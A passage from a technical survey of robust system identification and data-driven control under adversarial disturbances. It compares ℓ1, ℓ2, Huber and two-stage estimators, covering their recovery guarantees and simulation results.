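For the ℓ1-norm estimator, the signs of the entries of v(t) replace v(t)/‖v(t)‖₂, and the problem splits into a separate problem for each row of A. An attack that affects only the third state variable leaves the transition uncorrupted for every other row. Yalcin and colleagues therefore recommend the ℓ1 norm when each attack is known to affect few state variables, and the ℓ2 norm otherwise.

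### Attacks at regular intervals

Yalcin and colleagues first assume an attack every L steps. For a stable plant that has one state and starts at rest, they prove that L + 1 samples are enough to recover the system exactly for any L of at least 2, whatever the attack values. At L = 2, the adversary attacks half of the transitions.

The estimator succeeds because the state shrinks between attacks. With coefficient 0.8 and L = 2, an attack leaves the plant at some state x, the clean transition starts from x, and the next attacked transition starts from 0.8x. The clean transitions therefore carry 1/1.8, or 56%, of the weight. If attacks are rarer, recovery can also work for an unstable plant. With coefficient a and L = 3, the two clean transitions have relative weights 1 and a, and the attacked one has a², so recovery works for positive a up to about 1.618. This limit approaches 2 as L grows.

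For n states, the theorem requires L to be at least n + 1 and needs n + L samples, so the amount of data can grow linearly with n. A must be diagonalisable, and each push must set off motion that reaches all n directions within n steps. The eigenvalues of A must also satisfy an inequality, which holds for any stable plant if they are all equal and L = 2n. For n above 1, the theorem states that the true matrix is a minimiser, but not that it is the only one.

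The regular schedule greatly restricts the adversary. If the plant starts at rest, the first nonzero state marks the first attack, and the next n transitions must be free of attacks. A learner who knew the schedule could compute A from those n transitions alone. The estimator recovers the same A without knowing the schedule, but the theorem does not cover an adversary who attacks twice in a row.

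### Attacks at random times

If each step is attacked with probability p, independently of the other steps, attacks can occur at consecutive steps and outnumber the clean transitions. Yalcin and colleagues prove exact recovery for every p below 1, with probability approaching 1 as the record grows. They impose strong conditions on the attack values. Given the past, the direction of each attack must be uniformly random. Its signed length must be independent of the direction, have mean zero and have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, as any bounded quantity does. The adversary may still choose the scale of each attack, within fixed limits, based on what has happened so far. All singular values of A must also be below 1, so without an attack the state never grows from one step to the next.

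The stated justification for the conditions on the attack is that an adversary wants to stay hidden. Operators of power systems, for example, run statistical tests on their sensor data, and these tests would detect an attack with a nonzero average.

For the ℓ2-norm estimator, the number of samples needed grows roughly like n² log n and like 1/(1 − p)². The second factor is 4 at p = 0.5 and 100 at p = 0.9. If ρ is the largest singular value of A, there is also a factor of at least 1/(1 − ρ)³, which is 1,000 at ρ = 0.9. The bound for the ℓ1-norm estimator is smaller by a factor of n, but the difference seems to come from the proof, which replaces a ball with a smaller cube inside it. In the simulations, the ℓ2-norm estimator needed fewer samples.

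When the operator adds random inputs, both estimators also recover B, and the factor 1/(1 − p)² improves to p/(1 − p)². The guarantees no longer require the attacks to have a minimum variance, because the inputs move the plant enough to make the record informative.

### Why a majority of attacks need not be fatal

Recovery at p = 0.9 seems to contradict the argument that an adversary who controls half of the data can imitate a second plant. To imitate a plant with matrix A′, the adversary applies the disturbance v(t) = (A′ − A) x(t), so that every attacked transition follows A′. At p = 0.5, A and A′ then each fit half of the recorded transitions.

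The conditions of Yalcin and colleagues exclude this attack because its direction depends on the current state. With random directions, the attacked transitions scatter evenly around the true prediction A x(t), and no second matrix fits them. The adversary in their setting can attack most of the time with pushes of varying size, but it cannot choose their direction. The result therefore suits large accidental disturbances better than an intelligent opponent willing to risk detection.

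*Prevailing against Adversarial Noncentral Disturbances* gives a simple example of how an adversary can mislead estimation by choosing each disturbance based on the current state. The plant has one state, which starts between 0 and 1, and a coefficient between 0 and 1. At every step, the adversary applies a disturbance of size 1 with the opposite sign to the current state. The state then changes sign at every step, so any method that fits the next state to the current one estimates a negative coefficient, even though the true one is positive.

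The paper relaxes the conditions on the attack by using the ℓ1-norm estimator. It assumes only that, given the past, each entry of the push is equally likely to be positive or negative. Positive and negative pushes may differ in size, so their mean can be nonzero. For example, an adversary who pushes by +15 or by −2 with equal probability adds 6.5 per attack on average. Each entry of A x(t) is still the median of the corresponding entry of the next state, and medians minimise sums of absolute deviations. Under this assumption, the estimator recovers A for any p below 1. The ℓ2-norm estimator lacks this guarantee when n exceeds 1, because the average of v(t)/‖v(t)‖₂ need not be zero for such pushes.

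If the adversary can choose both the sign and the size of the attacks, the same paper proves recovery for p below 0.5. The proof adds imaginary attacks, also with probability p, that balance the signs of the real ones. Attacks of either type then occur with probability 2p, which is still below 1, so the theorem for balanced signs applies. Finally, the proof shrinks the imaginary attacks to zero, which can only help the estimator because the transitions they occupied become clean.

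Both theorems still require the attacks to have light tails and to spread the state in every direction. An attack that always adds exactly (A′ − A) x(t) to the state violates the spread condition. But if p is above one half, the adversary can make as many transitions follow A′ as follow A and use its remaining attacks to spread the state in every direction. So one half is the limit for arbitrary attacks, as the honest-majority argument implies.

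| Result | Attack times | Conditions on the attack values | Estimator | Samples, leading factors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yalcin and colleagues | Every L steps, L at least n + 1 | Each push excites all n directions | ℓ2 or ℓ1 | n + L |
| Yalcin and colleagues | Random, any p < 1 | Mean zero, uniformly random direction | ℓ2 | n²/(1 − p)² |
| Yalcin and colleagues | Random, any p < 1 | Mean zero, uniformly random direction | ℓ1 | n/(1 − p)² |
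| *Prevailing against Adversarial Noncentral Disturbances* | Random, any p < 1 | Each entry equally likely to be positive or negative; enough spread | ℓ1 | n/(p(1 − p)²) |
| *Prevailing against Adversarial Noncentral Disturbances* | Random, p < 0.5 | Arbitrary, with enough spread | ℓ1 | n/(p(1 − 2p)²) |

The last two denominators contain p because attacks also help identification. Without inputs, only the pushes excite the plant. The proofs in *Prevailing against Adversarial Noncentral Disturbances* count only the clean transitions that come directly after an attack, when the push has just moved the plant. For balanced signs, the required time is shortest at p = 1/3. For arbitrary attacks, the formula in the table is smallest at p = 1/6 and about 44 times larger at p = 0.47.

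These formulas describe how the recovery time scales, but an operator cannot use them to decide how long to record. The bounds in *Prevailing against Adversarial Noncentral Disturbances* also contain the tenth power of the ratio of the attacks' scale to their guaranteed spread, so doubling that ratio multiplies the bounds by 1,024.

### What the simulations found

Yalcin and colleagues simulated ten random plants for each setting. With five states and an attack probability p of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.8, the ℓ2-norm estimator recovered the true matrix every time, but took longer as p rose. At p = 0.7, the least-squares error levelled off above zero, while both unsquared estimators became exact. At p = 0.001, the ℓ2-norm estimator failed to recover the matrix within 500 steps because the few attacks hardly moved the plant. When the plants had inputs and p was 0.5, the recovery time grew as the number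 of states went from 5 to 10 to 15, but more slowly than the theorem's bound.

Another simulation used a six-state model of insulin and blood sugar, in which an insulin injection acts like an attack because it is large and takes effect at an unknown time. Both unsquared estimators recovered the model exactly at p = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, but least squares did not. The disturbances came from the same random distribution as in the other simulations, so the test used realistic equations but not patient data.

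The first experiment in *Prevailing against Adversarial Noncentral Disturbances* used disturbances that were equally likely to be positive or negative but much larger in one direction. When a state variable was positive, its disturbance was either between +1 and +3 or between −10 and −20, and the signs were reversed when it was negative. The ℓ1-norm estimator became exact in every setting, while the errors of least squares and the ℓ2-norm estimator levelled off.

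In the second experiment, positive and negative pushes were no longer balanced. Each entry of a push averaged 300 when the corresponding state variable was positive and 100 when it was negative, so the attacks nearly always pushed upward. The ℓ1-norm estimator recovered the matrix at p = 0.47. Closer to 0.5, its error alternated between zero and positive values, and at p = 0.5 it levelled off like the others. The theoretical limit therefore appears in practice, at least for this attack.

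### Nonlinear plants built from known functions

The estimators also apply to some nonlinear plants. Suppose that

x(t+1) = A f(x(t)) + v(t)

where f is a known list of functions of the state, called basis functions, and only the matrix A is unknown. For a pendulum, the list might contain the angle, the angular speed and the sine of the angle. The equation is nonlinear in the state but linear in A, so the learner replaces x(t) by f(x(t)) in the sum of residuals and solves the same convex problem. The null space condition changes in the same way, with ‖Δf(x(t))‖ in place of ‖Δx(t)‖.

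The new condition can be harder to satisfy. If the list contains both the angle θ and sin θ, the learner can distinguish them only by their difference, which is about θ³/6 for small angles. A transition that starts from an angle three times as large as the others then has 27 times the weight of each of the others along that direction, so a single attack at such a moment can outweigh 26 clean transitions. In the one-state linear plant, weight grows only in proportion to the state.

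*Prevailing against Adversarial Noncentral Disturbances* takes its lower bound on the contribution of clean transitions from work by Zhang, Yalcin, Lavaei and Sontag on plants of this kind. That work assumed attacks with mean zero. *Prevailing against Adversarial Noncentral Disturbances* states that its results for biased attacks should carry over to nonlinear plants, but leaves the proof to future work.

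### One attack spoils several outputs

When the sensors give only outputs, y(t) = C x(t) + D u(t), the learner cannot compute the residual of a state transition, so it relates each output to the recent inputs instead. Substituting the state equation into itself gives

y(t) = D u(t) + CB u(t−1) + CAB u(t−2) + … + C v(t−1) + CA v(t−2) + …

The Markov parameters, D, CB, CAB and so on, describe how the output responds over time to a single pulse of input. The learner applies random inputs and fits the first few Markov parameters by minimising the unsquared residuals. An attack enters every later output, multiplied by a higher power of A at each step, so a single attack corrupts a whole window of outputs. An output's residual is close to zero only if no attack occurred during the preceding window.

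Kim and Lavaei gave the first guarantee for this setting. The goal is to learn a simplified model of order k, meaning one with k internal variables, where k can be much smaller than the number of states n. The Ho–Kalman algorithm, a standard procedure, constructs such a model from D and the 2k − 1 Markov parameters from CB to CA^(2k−2)B. An output is then clean only if the preceding 2k − 1 steps were free of attacks, which has probability (1 − p)^(2k−1).

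Kim and Lavaei need this probability to exceed one half, so that clean outputs form a majority. They require p < 1/(4k − 2), which is sufficient because (1 − p)^(2k−1) is at least 1 − (2k − 1)p. This means p < 0.056 for k = 5 and p < 0.026 for k = 10. The condition is somewhat stricter than necessary, since at k = 5 clean outputs remain a majority up to p of about 0.074.

Recovery of the Markov parameters is exact only if A^(2k−1) is zero, which means the plant's state has no effect on it after 2k − 1 steps. Otherwise the older state still affects every output, and the error is at most of order √k ‖A‖^(2k−1), where ‖A‖ is the largest singular value of A. A larger k reduces this error if ‖A‖ is well below 1, but lowers the tolerable attack probability.

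Kim and Lavaei simulated plants with 300 states, 6 inputs and 9 outputs under attacks with p = 1/(4k), where each entry of an attack averaged 300 or 1,000. The least-squares error stayed above 1,000. For a plant in which the effect of past states disappears completely, the ℓ1-norm estimator became exact at both k = 5 and k = 10. For a general plant, k = 10 gave a smaller error than k = 5 but took longer to reach it.

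### Raising the tolerable attack rate to one half

*Bridging Batch and Streaming Estimations to System Identification under Adversarial Attacks* uses the ℓ2-norm estimator and extends the guarantee to every p below 0.5. Here k now stands for the number of Markov parameters the learner estimates, including D, so the window of pushes is k − 1 steps long.

For attacks that can hit any state variable, the paper requires only the latest h steps, not the whole window, to be clean more often than not. It treats the effect of earlier pushes as an error that the plant has already damped. If this effect shrinks by a factor ρ per step, the final error is of order ρ^h, where h is the largest whole number up to k − 1 with p < 1/(2h). For ρ = 0.6, the factor ρ^h is 0.01 at p = 0.05 (where h can be 9), 0.13 at p = 0.1 (h = 4) and 0.6 at p = 0.3 (h = 1). More data does not reduce this error, so even a plant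 without noise has an error floor once some of its states are hidden. The paper argues informally that no estimator can do better, because the learner knows nothing about the average effect of the older pushes.

A second theorem gives a smaller error for attacks that enter through a few known channels, such as certain actuators. It assumes that the learner knows the output matrix C and the matrix E through which the attacks enter, and that there are at least as many outputs as attack channels. If the latest attack also affects the outputs in directions that earlier attacks cannot reproduce, some combination H of the outputs contains the latest attack and cancels the few before it. The learner has to estimate H together with the response to the inputs.

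If p = 0.3 and the window is five steps long, all five steps are free of attacks with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. About 83% of the outputs are therefore corrupted, and the majority argument fails. Once the right combination H is applied, only the latest push matters, and it is absent 70% of the time. With any other candidate H, the older pushes matter too, so the proof can rely only on windows that are clean throughout. Given that the latest step is clean, the other four are also clean with probability 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. One term in the required recording time is divided by this probability, which makes that term about four times larger than if the other four steps were always clean.

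Longer windows improve the accuracy but require a much longer recording. The error has the factor (ρ/(1 − p))^h, where h is now the length of the window, so the theorem is useful only if p is also below 1 − ρ. For ρ = 0.6 and p = 0.3, the factor is 0.46 for five steps and 0.05 for twenty. In a twenty-step window, however, the probability that the remaining nineteen steps are all free of attack is only 0.7¹⁹, about 0.001. Another term in the recording time grows like 1/ρ^(2h), which is about 165 for five steps and 750 million for twenty.

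Another limit of the theorem is that it bounds the error only in the combination of Markov parameters that H selects. Several sets of Markov parameters may be consistent with that combination, so the estimate may not determine a full model. It can still be used to detect attacks, since a large residual after applying H indicates that an attack has just occurred.

### Estimating while the data arrive

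None of these theorems covers the time before enough data have accumulated. *Bridging Batch and Streaming Estimations to System Identification under Adversarial Attacks* fills this gap with an algorithm that updates the estimate once every k steps. If G is the current estimate of the Markov parameters, U(t) the stacked recent inputs and r(t) = y(t) − G U(t) the residual, the update is

G ← G + step size × (r(t)/‖r(t)‖₂) U(t)ᵀ

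If the result exceeds a preset norm, the algorithm scales it back. Only the direction of the residual enters the update, so with the same inputs, a large attack moves the estimate no further than a small one. Waiting k steps keeps successive windows of inputs from overlapping. With step sizes that shrink like 1/t, the expected error is of order k/√t until it reaches a floor of order k^(1/4) ρ^((k−1)/2).

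This guarantee requires p < 1/(2(k − 1)), which is about 0.026 at k = 20. Only the estimator that processes all the data at once is therefore guaranteed to tolerate every p below 0.5. The paper leaves a streaming version for attacks through known channels to future work.

The simulations again used 300 states, now observed by 30 groups of sensors that each measured ten of them. At k = 20, the error of the estimator that processes all the data spiked early and settled after about 1,000 steps. The streaming algorithm's error fell more steadily, especially when each update averaged over up to 100 past outputs. Running the streaming algorithm with three step-size rules for 10,000 steps took about 6 seconds in total, or 10 seconds with the averaging, compared with 248 seconds for the full ℓ2-norm estimator over 500 steps. The paper therefore recommends streaming at first and solving the full problem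 once, after the recovery time has passed. The operator has to judge when that is, because the theorem gives the recovery time only up to an unspecified constant.

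## Telling attacks apart from ordinary noise

A real plant has some noise at every step, so even the true matrix leaves a small residual on every clean transition. A learner therefore cannot recover the matrix exactly, and at best its error shrinks like 1/√T. To reach that rate, it has to separate the attacks from the noise before it knows the model.

### Averages and medians

Each transition pulls the estimate towards fitting that transition better, and the estimate settles where the pulls balance. For one row of A, a transition with residual r exerts a pull of r x(t) under least squares, and x(t) or −x(t) under the ℓ1-norm estimator, however large r is.

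Least squares acts like an average. Zero-mean noise pushes the estimate up as much as down, so its effects cancel. Attacks that favour one direction bias the estimate, and larger attacks bias it more.

The ℓ1-norm estimator acts like a median, so the size of an attack hardly matters, but under persistent noise it is often less accurate than least squares. By a classical result on medians, its error still shrinks like 1/√T when the noise is symmetric, but it needs about 1.6 times as much data as least squares for Gaussian noise and three times as much for uniform noise.

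### The Huber loss

Kim and Lavaei (2026), in *Huber-based Robust System Identification with Near-Optimal Guarantees Across Independent and Adversarial Regimes*, study a compromise for an operator who does not know which kind of disturbance the plant has. They minimise the sum of the Huber loss over all residuals, entry by entry. For a threshold μ, the loss is

H(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ μ, and H(r) = μ|r| − μ²/2 if |r| > μ

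The pull of a residual r is then r clipped to [−μ, μ]. A large μ gives least squares, and a μ close to zero gives the ℓ1-norm estimator.

In the earlier short trajectory with coefficient 0.8, where a push threw the plant from 6.4 to −10, least squares estimated the coefficient as 0.54. Under the Huber loss, the attacked transition pulls the estimate down with strength 6.4μ. The four clean transitions pull it back up with strength 328 times the estimate's error, where 328 is the sum of their squared starting states. The two balance when the estimate is too low by 6.4μ/328, or about 0.02μ, which gives 0.78 for μ = 1 and 0.798 for μ = 0.1. Once μ exceeds about 13.4, no residual is clipped and the estimate is 0.54 again.

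The same estimator can also be written as least squares with an explicit attack v(t) at every step. The learner minimises

Σ ½‖x(t+1) − A x(t) − v(t)‖₂² + μ‖v(t)‖₁

over A and all the v(t) together. The second term charges μ for each unit of attack, which keeps most of the v(t) at zero. Suppose μ = 1 and some entry has a residual of 5. Treating it all as noise costs 12.5, and treating it all as attack costs 5. The cheapest split is an attack of 4 and noise of 1, at a cost of 4.5, which is H(5). For a residual of 0.6, the cheapest attack is zero. In general the best attack is zero when |r| ≤ μ and otherwise leaves exactly μ unexplained, and substituting it back gives the Huber loss.

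### Guarantees for noise alone and for attacks alone

Kim and Lavaei's theorems apply to plants of the form x(t+1) = A f(x(t)) + disturbance, where the basis functions f are known. The theorems share three assumptions.

- The plant is stable in the sense that ρL < 1, where ρ is the largest singular value of A and L limits how fast f can change as the state changes. For a linear plant L = 1, so every singular value of A must be below 1.
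- Each entry of the disturbance is sub-Gaussian with scale σ, which means that its tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's.
- The data are informative. Given the past, the next f(x(t)) has a mean square of at least λ² in every direction. When there are only attacks, this has to hold just for the states that follow an attack.

The first theorem concerns noise that is independent over time and has mean zero. Each entry of the noise must also fall between −μ/2 and μ/2 with probability at least q, for some q above zero. This is necessary because a clipped residual does not respond to small changes in the estimate, so only the small residuals pin the estimate down. The error in each row of A is then, up to logarithms, at most of order

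(μ/q) · √n Lσ / (λ²(1 − ρL)√T)

once T exceeds a multiple of n²(Lσ/λ)⁴/(q²(1 − ρL)⁴).

If f is nonlinear, the noise must also be symmetric, because clipping can shift the mean of skewed noise. For example, noise that equals +3 with probability 0.2, 0 with probability 0.2 and −1 with probability 0.6 has mean zero, but clipping it at μ = 1 shifts the mean to −0.4. In a linear plant, this offset multiplies states that average to zero, so its effect averages out, but it biases the estimate when it multiplies a basis function with a positive average, such as x².

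The second theorem concerns attacks without noise. Each step is open to attack with probability p < 0.5, and the adversary picks the push after seeing every state so far. The error is then at most of order

μ · n²(Lσ)⁴ / (p(1 − 2p)λ⁵)

The proof compares the Huber sum with μ times the ℓ1 sum. For any residual r, H(r) lies between μ|r| − μ²/2 and μ|r|, so the Huber sum is below μ times the ℓ1 sum by at most μ²T/2. Kim and Lavaei show that the ℓ1 sum is smallest at the true matrix and grows by at least cT per unit of distance from it, for some constant c. The Huber sum of a candidate at distance d therefore exceeds that of the true matrix by at least cμTd − μ²T/2. This bound is positive when d > μ/(2c), so the minimiser is within μ/(2c) of the true matrix.

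In this second theorem, the required T grows like n⁵, compared with n² for noise alone, so doubling the number of states multiplies the bound by 32 under attack and by 4 under noise. The fifth power arises because the bound contains the tenth power of the disturbance vector's length, which grows like √n when every entry has the same scale.

### Why noise and attacks together defeat a single convex fit

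These guarantees do not cover the common case of a noisy plant under attack. *On a class of optimization-based robust estimators* (2017) had already considered regression with moderate noise on every sample and rare errors of any size. For dynamical systems, *On the Necessity of Two-Stage Estimation for Learning Dynamical Systems* (Kim and Lavaei, 2026) proves that no standard convex estimator converges to the true matrix under every such attack, no matter how long the record is.

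The theorem covers any estimator that minimises the sum of φ(x(t+1) − A x(t)), with or without a cap on the norm of A, where φ is convex, symmetric about zero and unbounded in every direction. These include least squares, the ℓ1-norm and ℓ2-norm estimators, and the Huber estimator. The noise is symmetric, and the attack probability can be any positive number.

The proof uses a plant with A = 0, whose next state is just noise plus any push.

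1. If the estimate converged to zero, the average pull at the candidate A = 0 would have to be zero.
2. On clean transitions the average pull is zero, because the noise is symmetric.
3. The adversary pushes the plant along its current state, with v(t) = c x(t)/‖x(t)‖. A convex loss that grows without bound rises at least linearly far from zero. For a large enough c, the attacked transitions therefore pull the estimate towards positive feedback with an average strength above zero.
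4. Nothing offsets this pull, so the estimate cannot converge to zero.

A scalar example shows the size of the error. Suppose the true coefficient is 0 and the noise is uniform between −1 and 1. With probability 0.1 at each step, the adversary adds a push of size 10 with the same sign as the current state. The states then have a mean absolute value of 1.45 and a mean square of 10.33.

Least squares converges to 0.1 × 10 × 1.45/10.33, or 0.14. Under the ℓ1 norm, attacked transitions pull the estimate upward with average strength 0.1 × 1.45 = 0.145. Raising the estimate by a small amount d changes the sign of a clean residual only if the noise was within d|x(t)| of zero, so the clean transitions push back with strength 0.9 × 10.33 × d. These forces balance at d = 0.016. A Huber fit gives the same 0.016 for any μ up to about 0.8, because a smaller μ weakens both forces in the same proportion.

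Without noise, the ℓ1-norm estimator would be exact here, because the clean residuals are zero at the true parameters, and moving the estimate would increase their total size by more than it reduced that of the corrupted residuals. Noise spreads the clean residuals away from zero, so they offset the effect of the corrupted data only after the estimate has moved.

The theorem does not establish how large the error is in general. Its attack acts only when all n state variables are open to attack at once, which for ten variables and p = 0.4 happens about once in 10,000 steps, so the resulting bias could be tiny. The theorem also does not cover non-convex losses that flatten beyond some point, so that large residuals have no influence on the fit, though these losses are harder to minimise. It also does not apply to outliers that falsify observations without affecting the plant. For a problem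 of that kind, *Outliers and Random Noises in System Identification* gives conditions under which the error vanishes asymptotically.

### Fit, discard and fit again

Kim and Lavaei get around the theorem with two convex fits and a filter between them. They treat each row of A, and so each state variable i, separately.

1. Fit the row with the ℓ1-norm estimator. Call the result å.
2. Keep the times t at which |xᵢ(t+1) − å·x(t)| ≤ β₁‖x(t)‖ + β₂, and discard the rest.
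3. Fit the row again by least squares on the times that remain.

The β₁ term allows for error in the first fit, which shifts a residual more when the state is larger, and β₂ allows for the noise.

In the scalar example, the first fit converges to 0.016. Clean residuals are then at most about 1.2 and attacked ones at least 8.8, so a threshold of 2 separates them. Least squares on the clean transitions converges to the true coefficient. After 10,000 steps, its standard error is about 0.002, an eighth of the ℓ1-norm estimator's asymptotic bias.

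Working row by row also handles a more aggressive adversary, who attacks each state variable independently with probability p < 0.5. With ten variables and p = 0.4, some variable is under attack in 99.4% of steps, so hardly any transition is entirely clean, but each row is still clean in most steps. The noise helps by exciting the variables that the adversary leaves alone. Solving n small linear programs is also faster, taking time of order n⁴ in total, compared with n⁶ for a single program covering the whole matrix.

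The error of the first fit is at most proportional to the noise scale, which the paper writes σₑ. As in the Huber proof, the ℓ1 sum would rise steadily away from the truth if there were no noise, and noise changes that sum by an amount of order Tσₑ. The full procedure has an error with three parts:

- an ordinary sampling error of order 1/√T, up to logarithms
- a bias from missed attacks, of order σₑ times their share of the record, with more weight on those that start from large states
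- a bias from clean transitions that the filter discards, also proportional to σₑ

The last part arises because a discarded clean transition usually had unusually large noise. If the filter trims one tail of the noise more than the other, the remaining noise no longer averages to zero. For linear plants, Kim and Lavaei bound this effect by a factor (α + 1/α)exp(−α²/2), where α = β₂/σₑ. The factor is 0.34 at α = 2, 0.037 at α = 3 and 0.0014 at α = 4. Raising the threshold therefore quickly reduces the harm from false alarms but lets larger attacks through. For nonlinear plants, the required T again grows like n⁵.

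The two biases vanish only if the filter makes no mistakes. A quieter plant would also reduce them, but it would be less excited and harder to identify. The paper therefore suggests adding a known random input, which the learner can subtract before fitting.

### Attacks about the size of the noise

If the adversary in the scalar example uses pushes of 0.5 instead of 10, the attacked residuals at the true coefficient lie between −0.5 and 1.5, and three quarters of them fall inside the ordinary noise range of −1 to 1. Even a filter that used the true coefficient could reject only the remaining quarter without also rejecting clean data. The attacked transitions that pass have a mean residual of 0.25 in the direction of the state, which causes a permanent error of 0.028 in least squares.

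| Method | Error that remains, pushes of 10 | Error that remains, pushes of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.140 | 0.072 |
| ℓ1-norm estimator | 0.016 | 0.072 |
| Huber estimator, μ = 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.072 |
| Two fits with a filter | 0 | 0.028, if the filter knows the true coefficient |

The small pushes do more lasting harm to the two-stage method than the large ones. The ℓ1-norm estimator also loses its whole advantage over least squares, because a push of 0.5 changes the sign of a residual only some of the time. Kim and Lavaei call such attacks stealthy and regard them as inherently intractable to detect, and they design the method for adversaries whose attacks are mostly large. An adversary who knows about the filter has every reason to keep pushes below its threshold. The harm is then limited by how large a push can be while still hidden in the noise, which is the same error floor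 as before, now for pushes on the plant.

### What the simulations found

Kim and Lavaei tested the Huber estimator on a three-state plant with eleven basis functions, including products, squares, a sine and a cosine. They set μ = 0.1 and recorded up to 2,500 steps. One run had noise uniform between −0.2 and 0.2. The other had no noise, but with probability 0.4 the adversary added pushes that averaged 0.2 per entry and varied more when the state was large.

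Under noise, the Huber estimator's error fell at the same rate as that of least squares, up to a constant factor. Under attack, the ℓ1-norm estimator was exact from about 100 steps on, and the Huber estimator's error levelled off at a small value, well below that of least squares. In simulations of the fitted models, the ℓ1 model failed to settle after training on noisy data, and the least-squares model diverged after training on attacked data, although the true plant was stable in both cases. The Huber model stayed stable and close to the true plant after training on either kind of data.

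A similar test in Kim and Lavaei's two-stage work used ten states, noise between −2 and 2 and μ = 0.75. The ordering was the same, and under attack the ℓ1-norm estimator became exact at about 130 steps. Going from three states to ten would multiply a bound of order n⁵ by about 400. The two tests used different plants, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the bound is very pessimistic. The theorems don't cover either plant, because functions such as x² and sin(x²) change ever faster as the state grows and have no finite L.

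In the test combining noise and attacks, the same ten-state plant received Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. For each state variable, the adversary had a 0.4 probability of adding a push of 20 in the direction of that variable. From 500 steps on, the ℓ1-norm estimator had a lower error than least squares in both rows examined. The two-stage method, with β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 3, did better still. However, its filter used a first fit to all 2,000 steps, even for the errors plotted for shorter records, so the comparison is fair only at the full length.

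Another experiment used a linear plant with ten states and noise of standard deviation 3. Least squares and the ℓ2-norm estimator levelled off at an error of about 0.3, while the ℓ1-norm estimator reached about 0.001. For scale, the true matrix had a norm of 1.5. In both experiments the attacks were far larger than the noise, so neither tested the harder case, in which the two are similar in size.

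### Choosing μ and the threshold

Kim and Lavaei advise taking the smallest μ for which the noise still falls between −μ/2 and μ/2 with positive probability. If the noise has a continuous density that is positive around zero, every μ above zero meets this condition, so there is no smallest value. In practice, the choice depends on how long a record the operator can collect. For uniform noise between −0.2 and 0.2, μ = 0.1 gives a probability q of 0.25. Reducing μ to 0.01 makes the error bound under attack ten times smaller, but q falls to 0.025 and the record required under noise becomes a hundred times longer. To choose μ, the operator has to know roughly how the noise is distributed near zero, either from the sensor's specifications or from a period known to be free of attacks.

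The two-stage theorem requires more than the noise scale σₑ. Its β₂ is a multiple of σₑ, but its β₁ must be at least as large as the worst-case error of the first fit. That error depends on p, λ, the scale of the attacks and a constant that the proof leaves unspecified, so an operator cannot compute it.

As a substitute, Kim and Lavaei suggest discarding transitions with very small or very large states, ranking the rest by the residual divided by the length of the state vector, and keeping those with the smallest ratios. In the linear experiment, they kept transitions with state lengths between 30 and 600 and ratios up to 0.1, after a plot of the residuals had shown two clearly separate groups. They do not analyse this procedure, and when attacks are close to the noise in size, the plot has no gap in which to place the cutoff.

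## Designing controllers directly from stored data that may be poisoned

A designer can also skip the model and compute control inputs directly from the stored data. This leaves no separate estimation step in which a robust estimator could replace least squares, so false readings enter the controller design directly. Most results assume a plant without noise, and their guarantees depend mainly on whether the operator has some data that the adversary could not reach.

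### Stored windows in place of a model

A noise-free linear plant can produce any weighted sum of trajectories it can produce individually. If the logged data are varied enough, a designer can therefore combine segments of them to construct any stretch of behaviour the plant can produce.

A sensor measures the state of the plant x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + u(t). An engineer starts the plant at rest, applies the inputs 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 and records the outputs 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0.8, 0.64. The columns below are the overlapping three-step windows of this log.

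| | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 | Window 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, step 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Input, step 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Input, step 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output, step 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output, step 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Output, step 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

The input rows form one Hankel matrix and the output rows another. In a Hankel matrix, each column is the previous one moved forward one step, so the entries along every rising diagonal are equal.

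Willems' fundamental lemma gives a condition under which such a log is rich enough. An input record is persistently exciting of order q if its Hankel matrix with windows of q steps has full row rank, so no row is a linear combination of the others. If the plant is controllable and the input record is persistently exciting of order n + L, then the weighted sums of the stored windows of length L are exactly the trajectories of length L that the plant can produce. Here n = 1 and L = 3, so the input must be persistently exciting of order 4. The seven inputs meet this condition because their Hankel matrix with four rows has a single 1 in each row and each column.

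*Secure Data Reconstruction* (Yan, Markovsky and Lygeros, 2025) uses a later version that can be checked directly on the log and does not require the plant to be controllable. With m inputs, the stored windows suffice if and only if the matrix of their inputs and outputs has rank mL + n. The table has the required rank of 4, which comes from three free inputs and one initial state.

Data-enabled predictive control, or DeePC, turns the lemma into a controller. At every step it searches for weights on the stored windows such that their sum

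1. begins with the inputs and outputs measured over the last T_p steps,
2. continues for T_f steps within the limits on inputs and outputs, and
3. has the lowest cost, usually a weighted sum of squared distances from a reference.

The controller applies the first input or inputs of this plan, takes new measurements and repeats the search.

Suppose the last input to the one-state plant was 0 and the last output was 5. To match this, window 4 must have weight 0 and window 5 weight 5, and the outputs then continue as 4 and 3.2. If the designer wants the final output to be zero and does not penalize inputs, window 3 needs weight −3.2. The controller therefore applies an input of −3.2 now, which is correct, without computing the coefficient 0.8.

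Model predictive control solves the same optimisation with a known model. Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026), in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, recount that DeePC gives the same inputs and outputs as model predictive control if the data are clean and noise-free, the plant is controllable and observable, T_p is at least n, and the stored input is persistently exciting of order n + T_p + T_f. A plant is observable if its inputs and outputs over several steps determine its state. For noisy data, engineers use regularised versions of DeePC, which penalise large weights and tolerate small mismatches.

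Other direct methods compute a fixed gain K for the feedback u(t) = K x(t). Let X₋ contain the recorded states, U the inputs and X₊ the next states. If a matrix G satisfies X₋G = I and UG = K, then A + BK = X₊G, so the designer can search for a G that makes X₊G stable. Suppose input 1 moves the state from 0 to 1 in one logged transition, and input 0 moves it from 1 to 0.8 in another. Then G is the column (K, 1) and X₊G is K + 0.8.

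A false reading corrupts at most two transitions in ordinary regression, but up to L columns of a Hankel matrix built from windows of length L. For example, a log of 120 steps with windows of 30 steps gives 91 columns, and one false reading near the middle of the log appears in 30 of them.

### How much tampering the attack studies needed

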